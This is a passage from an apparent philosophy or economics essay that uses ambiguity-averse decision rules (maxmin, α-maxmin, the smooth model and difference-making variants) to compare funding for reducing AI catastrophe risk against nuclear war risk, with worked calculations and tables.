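A threshold this low should make us suspicious of the argument. Somebody with an α of 0.05 puts 95% of the weight on the best case, so they *like* ambiguity. Since they still fund AI work, ambiguity aversion can't be the explanation. The rule uses only the ends of each interval, and one of the four ends is a 50% chance of catastrophe. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts α-maxmin partly because it needs no weights on the members of the set, but this leaves the sceptic's weights of 99% and 1% out of the calculation. Even at an α of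 0.5, the sceptic would have to treat AI risk as 25%, about forty times their own average.

To separate the two effects, let AI risk lie between 0% and 2% and nuclear risk between 0.5% and 1.5%, so that both have a midpoint of 1%. The AI option's lead is then

$$0.1 \times \big[0.005\alpha - 0.005(1-\alpha)\big] = 0.0005(2\alpha - 1)$$

This is positive if α is above one half, negative if it is below, and zero at one half. Here the attitude to ambiguity determines which risk takes priority, and aversion to ambiguity about the world favours the risk that people understand less well. The effect is modest, since even at an α of 1 the lead is only 0.0005, about a hundredth of the lead in the worked example.

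Dembo and colleagues analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. The values of α that best fit their choices clustered just above one half, which suggests mild ambiguity aversion. A person with such an α would rank AI first by a wide margin in the worked example and by a very small one in the equal-midpoint case.

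Sources define α in opposite ways. Greaves and colleagues use it as the weight on the worst case, as here, although the urn example in their footnote states the resulting preference backwards. Buchak uses it as the weight on the best case, so in her notation an ambiguity-averse person has an α below one half. In her example, the expected utility of a trip to the beach lies between 3.3 and 4.7, and an α of 0.25 gives the trip a value of 3.65. The same α in the formula above would give 4.35. A full maxmin chooser has an α of 0 in Buchak's notation, and anyone who put that 0 into the formula above would wrongly conclude that maxmin favours nuclear work.

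### Worst probabilities and worst outcomes

Maximin, the older rule that compares only worst outcomes, scores both options 0 in the worked example, the same as spending nothing.

Maximin favours an option that makes the worst outcome even slightly less bad over one that only makes it less likely. Buchak considers a catastrophe with a utility of −100 and a programme that lowers its probability by one percentage point, which she calls existential insurance. A health programme that adds 1 to utility whatever happens has the same expected benefit. But the catastrophe can still happen after the insurance, so the worst outcome is −100 with the insurance and −99 with the health programme. A maximin chooser therefore picks the health programme, because it would leave people slightly better off if a nuclear war happened.

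The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this feature to argue against maximin. Nobody can remove every chance of extinction, so a person who follows the rule has to do whatever is best assuming extinction is coming. The rule therefore implies that everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", which he finds implausible.

The objection does not apply directly to maxmin, because the probability of extinction still matters under that rule. Suppose a party adds some amount $g$ to the value of the world whether or not humanity survives. Under the worst prior, the party has an expected value of $0.49 + g$ and AI work has an expected value of 0.539. For the party to rank higher, $g$ would have to exceed 0.049, or about a twentieth of the value of humanity's entire future.

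A version of the objection returns if the credal set is permissive enough. If $c$ is the highest admissible probability of a third kind of catastrophe, one that no spending can affect, the benefit of AI work under the worst prior shrinks to $0.049(1-c)$. When $c$ is 0.999, the benefit is about 0.00005, and a reasonably good party might be worth as much. When $c$ is 1, the benefit is zero and any party is worth more. A credal set containing every possible probability assignment would include, for each act, one on which its worst outcome is certain, so maxmin would rank acts exactly as maximin does. Avoiding Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires some confidence that humanity is not doomed whatever anyone does, and ruling out only probabilities of exactly 100% is barely enough, since 99.9% would still be admissible.

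### Assumptions behind the result

The calculation assumes that we know how effective the money is. In Buchak's model, the ambiguity is about how much the money reduces the risk rather than how large the risk is, and ambiguity aversion counts against existential insurance.

It also assumes equal cuts. Suppose the budget would remove a fraction $r_A$ of AI risk or a fraction $r_N$ of nuclear risk. The worst prior is still the one with both risks at their upper ends, and AI work wins under maxmin if

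$$r_A \cdot \frac{a_H}{1-a_H} > r_N \cdot \frac{n_H}{1-n_H}$$

This comparison uses the odds of each catastrophe, which are 1 for AI, at an upper end of 50%, and about 0.02 for nuclear war. If nuclear spending removes a tenth of its risk, AI spending needs to remove only about 0.2% of AI risk to match it. If the upper end for AI is 5% instead, AI spending needs to remove about 3.9%. The choice between 5% and 50% therefore matters to a funder who thinks AI work is much less effective than nuclear work, even though AI work has the higher priority at either figure when both remove the same fraction of their risk.

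Independence covers several assumptions, and one of them, that the two catastrophes are independent within a single prior, need not affect the comparison. Let $a$ and $n$ be the probabilities of the AI and nuclear catastrophes, and let $j$ be the probability that both happen. Suppose that cutting either risk by a fraction $r$ reduces the cases where both would happen and the cases where only that one would by the same fraction. Then cutting AI risk adds $r(a-j)$ to the chance of survival, and cutting nuclear risk adds $r(n-j)$. The difference is $r(a-n)$, whether the catastrophes tend to occur together or to exclude each other.

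Spending on one risk could also affect the other. Nuclear diplomacy, for example, might help rival governments agree on limits to AI. For nuclear work to be the better choice under the worst prior, it would have to remove about 9.8% of AI risk through this side effect, almost as much as the AI budget removes directly.

The worked example also allows any AI estimate to be paired with any nuclear one, but evidence about one risk might constrain the other. If the highest AI estimates were admissible only alongside the lowest nuclear ones, the worst prior would be $a$ = 0.5 and $n$ = 0.005, and AI work's lead would grow slightly. The pairing matters when the two ranges are similar. Suppose the only admissible priors are $a$ = 0.02 with $n$ = 0.01, and $a$ = 0.01 with $n$ = 0.02. AI work does worst under the second prior, and nuclear work does worst under the first. The two options tie, and hedging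 between them becomes worthwhile, as it was for Ellsberg's gambler.

Finally, the result depends on survival being good under every admissible prior. Suppose the set also contains priors on which the future would be worse than extinction, with survival valued at −0.1. In the worst case, humanity now probably survives into that bad future, so preventing extinction makes the expected outcome slightly worse. Spending nothing scores −0.09940, AI work −0.09941 and nuclear work −0.09945. The differences are tiny, but maxmin now ranks spending nothing first.

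## Ambiguity about the difference one makes

The maxmin rule favours AI work if the funder cares about how the world turns out. Many donors instead care about how much good their own money does, compared with what would have happened if they had kept it. Such donors, if ambiguity-averse, will prefer grants whose *effect* depends less on which probabilities are right. This is difference-making ambiguity aversion, as opposed to the world-level kind, and in the worked example it puts nuclear work first.

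### The smallest gain

To apply maxmin to the difference an act makes, take its expected utility under each prior, subtract the expected utility of doing nothing under the same prior, and score the act by the lowest result:

$$D(f) = \min_{P \in C}\big[EU_P(f) - EU_P(\text{nothing})\big]$$

The gain is $0.1a(1-n)$ for AI work and $0.1n(1-a)$ for nuclear work. The lowest and highest gains occur where both risks are at an end of their range, so four priors are enough:

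| AI risk $a$ | Nuclear risk $n$ | Value if nobody spends | Gain from AI work | Gain from nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.9940 | 0.0000995 | 0.0004995 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.9790 | 0.000098 | 0.001998 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.4975 | 0.04975 | 0.00025 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.4900 | 0.04900 | 0.00100 |

Work on either risk produces its smallest gain when that risk is low and the other is high. The smallest gain is 0.000098 for AI work and 0.00025 for nuclear work, so nuclear work ranks higher by this measure.

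Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the ranking for someone with a single prior, because it takes the same number off both options. It can change the ranking under maxmin, because the lowest value of a sum is not generally the sum of the lowest values. Someone who applies maxmin to the value of the whole world treats AI work as insurance against the worst priors, since it makes the value of the future less ambiguous. Subtracting the baseline leaves only the gain from each option, and the gain from AI work is more ambiguous. It varies by a factor of about 500, while the gain from nuclear work varies by a factor of 8.

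The effect is clearest when both risks have the same midpoint. In the earlier case, with AI risk between 0% and 2% and nuclear risk between 0.5% and 1.5%, world-level α-maxmin put AI work ahead by $0.0005(2\alpha - 1)$. The same rule applied to the gains puts *nuclear* work ahead by $0.00049(2\alpha - 1)$. Both leads are zero when α is one half.

In the worked example, the midpoints are far apart. AI work's highest gain is so much larger than nuclear work's that only an extreme chooser, with α above about 0.997, would put nuclear work first. The people in Dembo and colleagues' experiment, whose α values clustered just above one half, would fund AI work on either view of what they care about.

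### Low estimates and very high ones

World-level maxmin looked at the upper ends of the two ranges. Difference-making maxmin depends on all four ends, and AI work comes first if

$$a_L(1-n_H) > n_L(1-a_H)$$

When neither catastrophe is close to certain, the lowest probability estimates matter most, so sceptics have the influence that alarmed forecasters had before. The surveyed AI researchers' answers included 0%. If a funder treats that answer as admissible, the lowest gain from AI work is zero, and nuclear work takes priority as long as every admissible nuclear estimate is above zero and no admissible AI estimate reaches 100%.

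Including a sceptical estimate of nuclear extinction risk has the opposite effect. If the other three endpoints stay the same, AI work comes first when the lowest nuclear estimate is below about 0.2%. Ord's, Grilo's and the median superforecaster's estimates are all below this threshold. If a funder includes any of them and keeps 0.1% as the lowest AI estimate, both versions of maxmin rank AI work first.

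Very high AI estimates also help AI work, though by an odd route. They don't affect its lowest gain, which occurs when AI risk is low. They reduce the lowest gain from nuclear work, because saving the world from nuclear war is worth little if AI then destroys it. If $A$ is the upper end for AI, nuclear work's lowest gain is $0.0005(1-A)$. This equals 0.000098 when

$$A = 1 - \frac{0.000098}{0.0005} = 0.804$$

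When the upper end is above about 80%, the comparison again favors AI work. With Yudkowsky's 95% as the upper end, the lowest gain from nuclear work is 0.000025, roughly a quarter of the lowest gain from AI work.

This return to AI depends on valuing only a future that escapes both catastrophes. Suppose instead that a world that avoids nuclear war but later suffers an AI catastrophe is worth a fraction $s$ of a world that escapes both, because people live good lives in the meantime. Nuclear work's gain becomes $0.1n(1-a+sa)$, and AI work's gain shrinks to $0.1a(1-n)(1-s)$. If $s$ is above about 16%, nuclear work takes priority however high the AI estimates are. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and expects an AI catastrophe to be decades away could easily put $s$ that high, but someone who counts all the generations that might follow would put it close to zero.

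### The bet an altruist already holds

Philosophers drew this distinction to answer an objection to work on extinction risk in general. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. An ambiguity-averse critic might object that good evidence narrows the estimates of what malaria nets achieve, while the effect of spending on extinction risk is largely a guess, and so prefer to fund the nets. Greaves and MacAskill reply that ambiguity aversion is irrational. They also reply that the critic has assumed aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes, whereas an ambiguity-averse altruist should care about ambiguity in the state of the world.

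Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the second reply with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose you already hold a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the unknown urn is red. Somebody offers you a second ticket, which pays another $100 on black, and you can choose which urn it applies to. If between 30 and 70 of the unknown urn's balls are red, the expected winnings are:

| Second ticket | What it adds | Total with the first ticket |
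|---|---|---|
| Black from the known urn | $50 | $80 to $120 |
| Black from the unknown urn | $30 to $70 | $100 |

Someone who dislikes ambiguity about their total winnings should take the second ticket on the unknown urn, because one of their two tickets is then sure to win. If they consider only what the second ticket adds, they will choose the known urn, which leaves their total winnings ambiguous.

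Humanity cannot avoid holding a ticket of the first kind, because its risk of extinction is ambiguous. Greaves and MacAskill cite collections of estimates of that risk ranging from about 1% to 50%, and see no reason to think that work on, say, pandemic preparedness would add to the ambiguity. The claim can be stronger for AI work that cuts the risk proportionally, because such work narrows the range of values the future might have. But it cancels only a tenth of the existing bet, whereas the second ticket cancels all of it.

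Their argument compares extinction risk with malaria nets, and it is easy to misapply to a choice between two extinction risks. Nuclear work looks safe only compared with AI work. Buchak's example of a charity whose chance of success is small and perhaps unknown is a programme that makes nuclear annihilation less likely. A donor who ranks nuclear work above AI work because its effect is less ambiguous has to consider whether the same reasoning ranks malaria nets above both.

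On the worked example's assumptions, aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes usually doesn't favor malaria nets over work on either risk. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, nuclear work's lowest gain of 0.00025 amounts to 2 million lives, and AI work's lowest gain amounts to about 780,000. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with nets at around $4,000, so nets would need about $8 billion to match the first figure and $3 billion to match the second. Any smaller budget that could remove a tenth of either risk would do more than the nets, even in the worst case. Extinction work looks so ambiguous mostly because of doubt about whether the money would remove a tenth of either risk.

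Greaves and MacAskill describe assumptions under which the nets save more lives per dollar than AI safety spending. If the future holds only $10^{14}$ people, AI risk is 0.001%, and a billion dollars removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, against 0.025 for nets. They think these numbers are unreasonable as a best guess and, less confidently, that no reasonable credal set would include them. Whether the set includes them matters to someone who applies maxmin to the difference they make, because that person ranks options by their lowest expected gain across the set.

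A similar distinction applies to risk aversion, where the probabilities are known. In the interview *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Greaves points out that people who want to be confident of making a difference should avoid extinction work, since their contribution has only a minuscule chance of deciding the outcome. People who are risk-averse about the value of the world should be keener on it than risk-neutral people are. Neither kind of risk aversion changes the ranking of AI and nuclear war in the worked example. The future there is either saved or lost, so each option's gain is the probability that the money saves it. Under a single prior, even a risk-averse donor picks the option with the higher probability, so only ambiguity can make donors who care about the difference they make disagree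 with donors who care about the value of the world.

People often conflate the two distinctions. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, lists three attitudes: wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, wanting one's actions not to be useless or harmful, and disliking ambiguity. A donor who dislikes ambiguity still has to specify what the ambiguity is about.

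### Two donors who save fewer lives than they could

Greaves and colleagues also object that people who share difference-making ambiguity aversion can jointly do worse than they certainly would have done by choosing differently. Suppose Bussaba and Rochana each choose one of Ellsberg's urns to bet on, and one ball is drawn from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more, $10 + x$.

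If both bet on the same urn, exactly one of them wins. This saves 10 lives if they choose the known urn and $10 + x$ if they choose the unknown urn, so both choosing the unknown urn is better whatever the balls turn out to be.

Each of them may nevertheless choose the known urn. Say the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, and $x$ is 0.5. Betting on the known urn saves 5 lives in expectation. Betting on the unknown one saves between 4.2 and 6.3, which α-maxmin scores as

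$$4.2\alpha + 6.3(1-\alpha) = 6.3 - 2.1\alpha$$

This score is below 5 if α is above about 0.62. With no bonus, the score would be $6 - 2\alpha$ and the threshold would be 0.5, which is Ellsberg's ordinary case. At an α of 1, the two women would turn down any bonus smaller than 2.5 lives.

Talking to each other wouldn't help Bussaba and Rochana. The difference Bussaba makes doesn't depend on what Rochana does, so even if Rochana promised to bet on the unknown urn, Bussaba would still prefer the known one. Two donors with *world-level* aversion could also both bet on the known urn, if each expected the other to. If one bets on the known urn, the other saves 10 lives for certain by joining her, but might save only 9.2 in expectation by betting on the unknown urn. But if these donors can talk, they can agree to bet on the unknown urn, and then neither has a reason to break the agreement.

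Greaves and colleagues conclude that difference-making ambiguity aversion is not purely benevolent. A purely benevolent person, in their sense, prefers one thing to another exactly when it is better. They argue that when benevolent people fail to bring about the best available result, the cause is usually a false belief, a disagreement about the facts or a lack of communication. Here only the donors' preferences can explain the failure. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, since someone could insist that benevolent people can still jointly fail in this way. They also don't claim that the preference is always wrong, because benevolence may not be the only thing that matters morally.

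The same paper has a stronger objection to risk aversion about the difference one makes, but it doesn't carry over to ambiguity aversion. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails if a donor does nothing. One act raises these values to 20 and 10. Another leaves heads at 10 and raises tails to slightly more than 20. The second act offers the better prospect for the world, because it gives even chances of 10 and slightly more than 20, while the first gives even chances of 10 and 20. But the first is certain to make a difference of 10, while the second makes a difference of either 0 or slightly more than 20, so a donor who is risk-averse about their own difference may choose the worse prospect. Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't lead to this choice, because the odds of the coin are known and the second act makes the larger expected difference. More generally,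 α-maxmin applied to one's difference never prefers an act that offers the worse prospect in this sense under every admissible prior. The case against difference-making ambiguity aversion therefore rests mainly on examples like Bussaba and Rochana's.

Such examples need bets that offset each other. Two AI research programmes might do this if they made opposite assumptions about how advanced systems will behave, so that exactly one would succeed. Two donors could each reject a different programme as too ambiguous and fund something less useful, even though the two programmes together were certain to yield one success. The bets in the worked example don't offset each other in this way. If two funders both choose nuclear work, they haven't passed up a result that was certain to be better, because nuclear work does more good if AI risk is 0.1%. This argument therefore doesn't show that they chose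 badly, though they may have.

### Reasons to care about one's own difference

Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who want to make a difference may be looking for meaning in their own lives. A donor who pays for malaria nets can think of children who are alive because of the gift, but if the money instead funds work on a catastrophe that was never going to happen, it has, in one clear sense, achieved nothing. Someone who wants their sacrifices to achieve something has reason to dislike uncertainty about whether they did.

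According to the paper, this is hard to reconcile with the motive most such donors claim to have. If the donor's life is supposed to gain meaning *through* benevolence, a policy that conflicts with benevolence is a strange way to get it. That seems right for a donor who set out to do as much good as possible. The objection has less force for one who openly wants both a better world and a part in improving it, and who accepts that pursuing the second may mean achieving less of the first.

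A foundation can give a less personal reason. It has to account for other people's money, and its donors may reasonably ask what their grants achieved rather than how the world is doing. This is a good reason to prefer work whose results can be checked, but it only weakly favours nuclear work over AI work. In either field, if the catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the grant prevented it. Both fields could also have projects with visible intermediate results, such as a signed treaty or a safety test that companies adopt.

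In many kinds of charity, donors know far more about the effect of a grant than about the state of the world, and can therefore judge grants by what they know. They can't do this for proportional cuts in risk, because the gain from AI work is $0.1a(1-n)$, which nobody can estimate without estimating both risks.

### What to compare an act with

The difference one makes has to be measured against a baseline, which so far has been spending nothing. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects to fixing any such default, although he is quite sympathetic to the wish to make a difference. He mainly discusses risk aversion and says that only some of his objections extend to ambiguity.

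Consequentialists judge an option only by its consequences, and whether we call it "acting" or "doing nothing" is not one of them. Giving inaction a special role therefore brings back a distinction that consequentialists normally reject.

He also worries that a fixed default leads to paralysis. Suppose that doing nothing causes a tornado in one state of the world and acting causes an equally bad one in another. If each state has a known probability of one half, a risk-averse difference-maker prefers to do nothing, because acting might make things worse. An ambiguity-averse one is indifferent, because the expected difference is zero. But the objection also applies to ambiguity aversion when the odds are unclear. If the first state's probability could be anything from 30% to 70%, the expected difference from acting ranges from −0.4 to +0.4 tornadoes avoided. Maxmin then ranks doing nothing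 above acting, although the two options are symmetric, and it would reverse the ranking if acting were the default.

His remaining objection is that a default can protect whatever people are already doing. If the comparison is with the present plan, any change of plan risks losing the good that the plan might have done. The worked example shows how much this matters. Each score below is the option's lowest expected difference from the default:

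| Default | AI work | Nuclear work | Spending nothing | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0 | Nuclear |
| Fund AI work | 0 | −0.0495 | −0.0498 | AI |
| Fund nuclear work | −0.0019 | 0 | −0.0020 | Nuclear |
| Pick one of the three at random | −0.0006 | −0.0164 | −0.0167 | AI |

A foundation that already funds AI work and one that already funds nuclear work would each keep funding that work, even if they had the same credal set and the same degree of ambiguity aversion.

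The random default in the last row, one of St Jules's own proposals, represents what someone would do if they couldn't tell the options apart. AI work comes first under this default because it can do only slightly worse than a random pick, while nuclear work can do much worse. But in an April 2026 comment, St Jules points out that if the random option means random tiny actions, such as a muscle twitch or a fraction of a second of thought, it will achieve nothing. The default would then be the same as doing nothing, and nuclear work would come first again.

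Another proposal keeps the default but scores both the change from the default to the act and the change from the act to the default, then subtracts the second score from the first. Under maxmin this gives the lowest gain plus the highest gain, which is 0.0498 for AI work and 0.0022 for nuclear work. AI work scores much higher, but the lowest and highest gains now have equal weight, as they do when α is one half, so treating the default fairly has removed the ambiguity aversion.

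St Jules also considers using each option in turn as the default. Adding up the scores from the first three rows of the table gives −0.0018 for AI work, −0.0493 for nuclear work and −0.0517 for spending nothing. A more permissive version rejects an option only if some other option does at least as well against every default and better against at least one. This rules out spending nothing but neither kind of work, since nuclear work scores higher when the default is to spend nothing and AI work scores higher when the default is AI work. He acknowledges the drawback that, under most of these methods, whether one option beats another can depend on which other options are available.

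Finally, he suggests comparing every act with the best conceivable outcome. In the worked example, that outcome has a value of 1 under every prior, so subtracting it lowers every act's score by 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The donor therefore follows world-level maxmin again and funds AI work.

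## Milder aversion and the condition that fixes its direction

The maxmin and α-maxmin rules ignore a decision-maker's beliefs about which priors are more likely to be right, so even a confident sceptic can end up funding AI work under them. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a rule that uses those beliefs and allows for ambiguity aversion of any strength.

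### Weights on priors and a concave function

To apply the smooth ambiguity rule, a decision-maker works out an act's expected utility under each prior, passes each result through an increasing function φ, and averages the results. The weights $\mu(P)$ in the average express how plausible the decision-maker finds each prior:

$$V(f) = \sum_P \mu(P)\,\varphi\big(EU_P(f)\big)$$

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with the priors averaged into one. If φ is concave (it flattens as it rises), an improvement counts for more under a pessimistic prior than under an optimistic one.

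Suppose humanity's chance of survival is either 50% or 90%, and both are equally plausible. If φ is linear, this uncertain chance is as good as a known chance of 70%. If φ = ln S, where S is the chance of survival, it is as good as a known 67.1%, and if φ = −1/S, it is as good as a known 64.3%. Under maxmin, it is as good as a known 50%.

A decision-maker may reasonably treat a 20% weight on a prior differently from a 20% chance in a lottery. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who hears different probabilities of success from different experts and has some opinion about how credible each expert is. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but that guess is much shakier than the odds of a lottery, so the manager may want to be more cautious about it. A funder comparing forecasts of AI catastrophe is in much the same position.

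The smooth rule also separates information from caution, because two funders can agree on every weight and differ only in φ. It takes into account every expected utility, not only the lowest and highest. In the working version of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues compare two acts under four equally plausible priors. One has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and the other has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. The α-maxmin rule ranks them equally for every α because their lowest and highest values match. A funder using the smooth rule with a concave φ prefers the first, because its value depends less on which prior is right.

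The rule requires someone to assign weights to the priors. In principle, a person's bets on which prior is right would reveal these weights, but a single outcome could hardly settle a bet on whether AI risk had been 0.1% or 50%. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from preferences over ordinary acts instead. They also study the case where the decision-maker believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. That belief is more reasonable for an urn that people can draw from repeatedly than for extinction.

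### How far the sceptic moves

The earlier sceptic puts 99% weight on an AI risk $a$ of 0.1% and 1% on a risk of 50%. In this example, nuclear risk $n$ is independently either 0.5% or 2%, with equal weights. The chance of survival under each prior is $S = (1-a)(1-n)$.

In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) use a "distorted" probability to describe the effect of φ. If $p$ is the probability of the bad event under a prior, $U$ is the expected utility under that prior and $\varphi'$ is the slope of φ, the distorted probability is

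$$\hat p = \frac{E[\,p\,\varphi'(U)\,]}{E[\,\varphi'(U)\,]}$$

where $E$ is the average over priors, using the decision-maker's weights. When choosing among small changes, an ambiguity-averse person acts like an expected utility maximiser who believes $\hat p$. The formula multiplies each prior's weight by the slope of φ at that prior and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Since a concave φ is steepest where expected utility is low, the bad priors gain weight.

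In the worked example $U$ is simply $S$. The slope of ln S is 1/S, so halving the chance of survival doubles a prior's relative weight. The nuclear terms cancel, and the sceptic's distorted AI risk is

$$\hat a = \frac{0.99 \times \frac{0.001}{0.999} + 0.01 \times \frac{0.5}{0.5}}{0.99 \times \frac{1}{0.999} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{0.5}} = \frac{0.01099}{1.01099} \approx 1.09\%$$

The slope of −1/S is 1/S², so halving the chance of survival quadruples the relative weight. The table's last column gives the value of a small proportional cut in AI risk, divided by the value of the same proportional cut in nuclear risk.

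| φ | Weight on a 50% AI risk | Distorted AI risk | Distorted nuclear risk | AI work relative to nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0% | 0.60% | 1.25% | 0.48 |
| ln S | 2.0% | 1.09% | 1.26% | 0.86 |
| −1/S | 3.9% | 2.03% | 1.26% | 1.63 |

Both concave functions raise the priority of AI work, but only −1/S is concave enough to rank it above nuclear work. The value of reducing nuclear risk barely changes, because survival is almost as likely when that risk is 2% as when it is 0.5%. When calculated for the full tenth of the risk that the budget removes, the last two ratios are 0.83 and 1.49, so the ranking is the same.

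The functions ln S and −1/S belong to a family with slope $1/S^\gamma$, where γ is 1 for ln S and 2 for −1/S. The sceptic switches to AI work when γ passes about 1.23. Someone with that γ would value an even chance of a 50% or a 90% survival probability the same as a known 66.4%. This aversion is clear but not extreme, so such a sceptic could reasonably prioritise either AI risk or nuclear war.

A firmer sceptic, who gave a 50% AI risk a weight of one in a billion, would need much stronger ambiguity aversion to put AI work first, with γ at about 25. At that level, the even chance of 50% or 90% is worth no more than a known 51.5%, close to the 50% that maxmin would give. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that the smooth rule approaches maxmin as aversion grows without limit.

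The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent designed the closely related *multiplier rule* for people who distrust their own model. In one version, the chooser takes an act's expected value under every possible reweighting of the priors, adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the original weights, and scores the act by the lowest total. This gives the same ranking as the smooth rule with $\varphi(S) = -e^{-kS}$, where a larger $k$ means a smaller penalty. The sceptic switches to AI work at a $k$ of about 1.74. But a sceptic who first averages the priors into one and then applies the rule to the *outcomes* never switches, because the outcomes are all-or-nothing and so only the average chance of survival matters.

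All these calculations apply φ to the value of the world. If a donor applies it instead to the difference the money makes, aversion lowers the priority of AI work, as it did under maxmin. If φ is the logarithm of the gain, the value of AI work relative to nuclear work falls from 0.48 to about 0.11.

### When aversion raises effort

Alary and colleagues prove a general condition for the direction of the effect (Lemma 1). Let $U(e)$ be a person's expected utility under one prior when they put in effort $e$, and let $U_e$ be the marginal value of effort, or what a little more effort would add under that prior. Someone without ambiguity aversion increases effort until the average of $U_e$ across priors is zero. Aversion raises effort above that level, whatever the weights on the priors, if and only if $U_e$ is higher under priors where $U$ is lower, meaning that effort is worth most under the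 priors on which things are worst.

An ambiguity-averse person multiplies each prior's $U_e$ by the slope of φ, which is steepest where $U$ is low. If $U_e$ is also highest there, the weighted average rises from zero to a positive value, so more effort is worthwhile. If $U_e$ is highest where $U$ is high, aversion lowers effort by the same argument.

The lemma explains why ambiguity aversion makes investors put less into ambiguous assets but can make funders spend more on reducing an ambiguous danger. Klibanoff and colleagues describe an investor who divides a dollar between a safe asset that returns 15% and an ambiguous one that either doubles the money or returns it unchanged. The chance of doubling is either one quarter or three quarters, and the investor gives the two equal weight. As the investor's ambiguity aversion rises from 0 to 200 on their measure, the amount in the safe asset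 rises from 13 cents to 68 cents. Buying more of the ambiguous asset helps most if the chance of doubling is three quarters, which is when the investor is already doing well. Work on AI risk has the opposite pattern, since it does most good if the risk turns out to be high.

### Softening a loss and making it less likely

Economists distinguish *self-insurance*, which is spending to make a loss less severe, from *self-protection*, which is spending to make it less probable (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, *Prevention and Precaution*, 2025). A sprinkler system that limits the damage from a fire is self-insurance, and safer wiring is self-protection. Food stocks that would help people survive a nuclear winter are closer to self-insurance, while arms control is self-protection.

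Alary and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance but can lower self-protection. Whether it lowers self-protection depends on how the cost of effort changes.

Suppose a homeowner has $40,000, of which a fire would destroy $30,000. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, so it is 200 without a fire and 100 after one. The chance of a fire is either 10% or 50%, with equal weight on each. Without ambiguity aversion, she acts on the average, 30%. With it, she puts three quarters of the weight on the 50% figure and acts on a distorted probability of 40%. The table shows roughly how much she would pay for each of three measures.

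| Measure | Without aversion | With aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the damage by $100 | $46 | $57 |
| Cut the chance of fire by one percentage point | $308 | $286 |
| Cut the chance of fire by one hundredth of itself | $92 | $114 |

Reducing the damage is worth more to her because it helps only if there is a fire, and she now gives a fire more weight. Cutting the chance of fire by one point adds 1 to her expected utility whether that chance is 10% or 50%, so aversion does not change the benefit. But she has to pay for the cut whether or not her house burns down, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her after a fire. Since she gives that outcome more weight, each dollar she spends lowers her expected utility by about 8% more than it would without aversion, and she is willing to pay less for the cut.

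In *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, Snow (2011) reaches the opposite conclusion, that aversion raises self-protection. He assumes that effort removes the same *fraction* of the probability under every prior, as in the last row of the table. Aversion still raises the cost of spending a dollar, but it raises the benefit more, because a hundredth of 50% is a bigger cut than a hundredth of 10%.

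A sketch of Snow's proof shows why the benefit always dominates. If θ measures how high the risk is under a prior, the marginal value of effort is $m\theta - c$, where $c$ is what an extra dollar would be worth if the loss did not happen. This expression averages zero at the effort a person without ambiguity aversion chooses. Since $c$ is positive, $m$ must be positive too, so effort is worth more under priors with higher risk, as Lemma 1 requires. Hong and Seog, in *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance Demand When Indemnity is Uncertain*, describe the same mechanism as a reduction in spread, because a little more effort than that person chooses brings the expected utilities under different priors closer together without changing their average.

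Alary and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible because they assume different things about what effort does. The timing of the payment also matters. In Berger's *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (2014), people pay for prevention in one period and learn whether the loss happens in the next. They know how rich they are when they pay, so ambiguity aversion affects how they value the benefit of prevention but not the cost.

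Without the cost, the results are simpler. If effort removes the same *fraction* of the risk under every prior, aversion raises effort, provided that aversion doesn't increase as prospects improve. If effort removes the same *amount* under every prior, constant aversion leaves effort unchanged, as does maxmin, while aversion that decreases as prospects improve, as with ln S and −1/S, raises it. Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant aversion corresponds to the exponential φ of the multiplier rule.

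The example of an even chance of a 50% or a 90% survival probability shows the size of these effects. Raising both figures by one percentage point is worth one point to someone without ambiguity aversion and to a maxmin chooser, and about 1.04 points to someone with φ = ln S. Removing a tenth of the risk adds five points under the bad prior and one under the good prior. That is worth 3 points without aversion, about 3.7 with φ = ln S and 5 under maxmin. Aversion therefore greatly raises the value of proportional cuts but barely changes the value of fixed cuts.

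Berger's timing seems the better model for grants on AI or nuclear risk, since a foundation spends its money years before any catastrophe it hopes to prevent. Alary and colleagues' argument about cost also fits extinction poorly, because it needs an extra dollar to be worth more after the loss than before it, and after extinction nobody is left to value the dollar. If the payment and the catastrophe fell in the same period, giving more weight to extinction would shrink the expected utility lost by spending, and ambiguity aversion would raise self-protection even for fixed cuts. Their argument is a much better fit for a nuclear war that leaves many poor survivors.

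### Proportional and fixed cuts in the two risks

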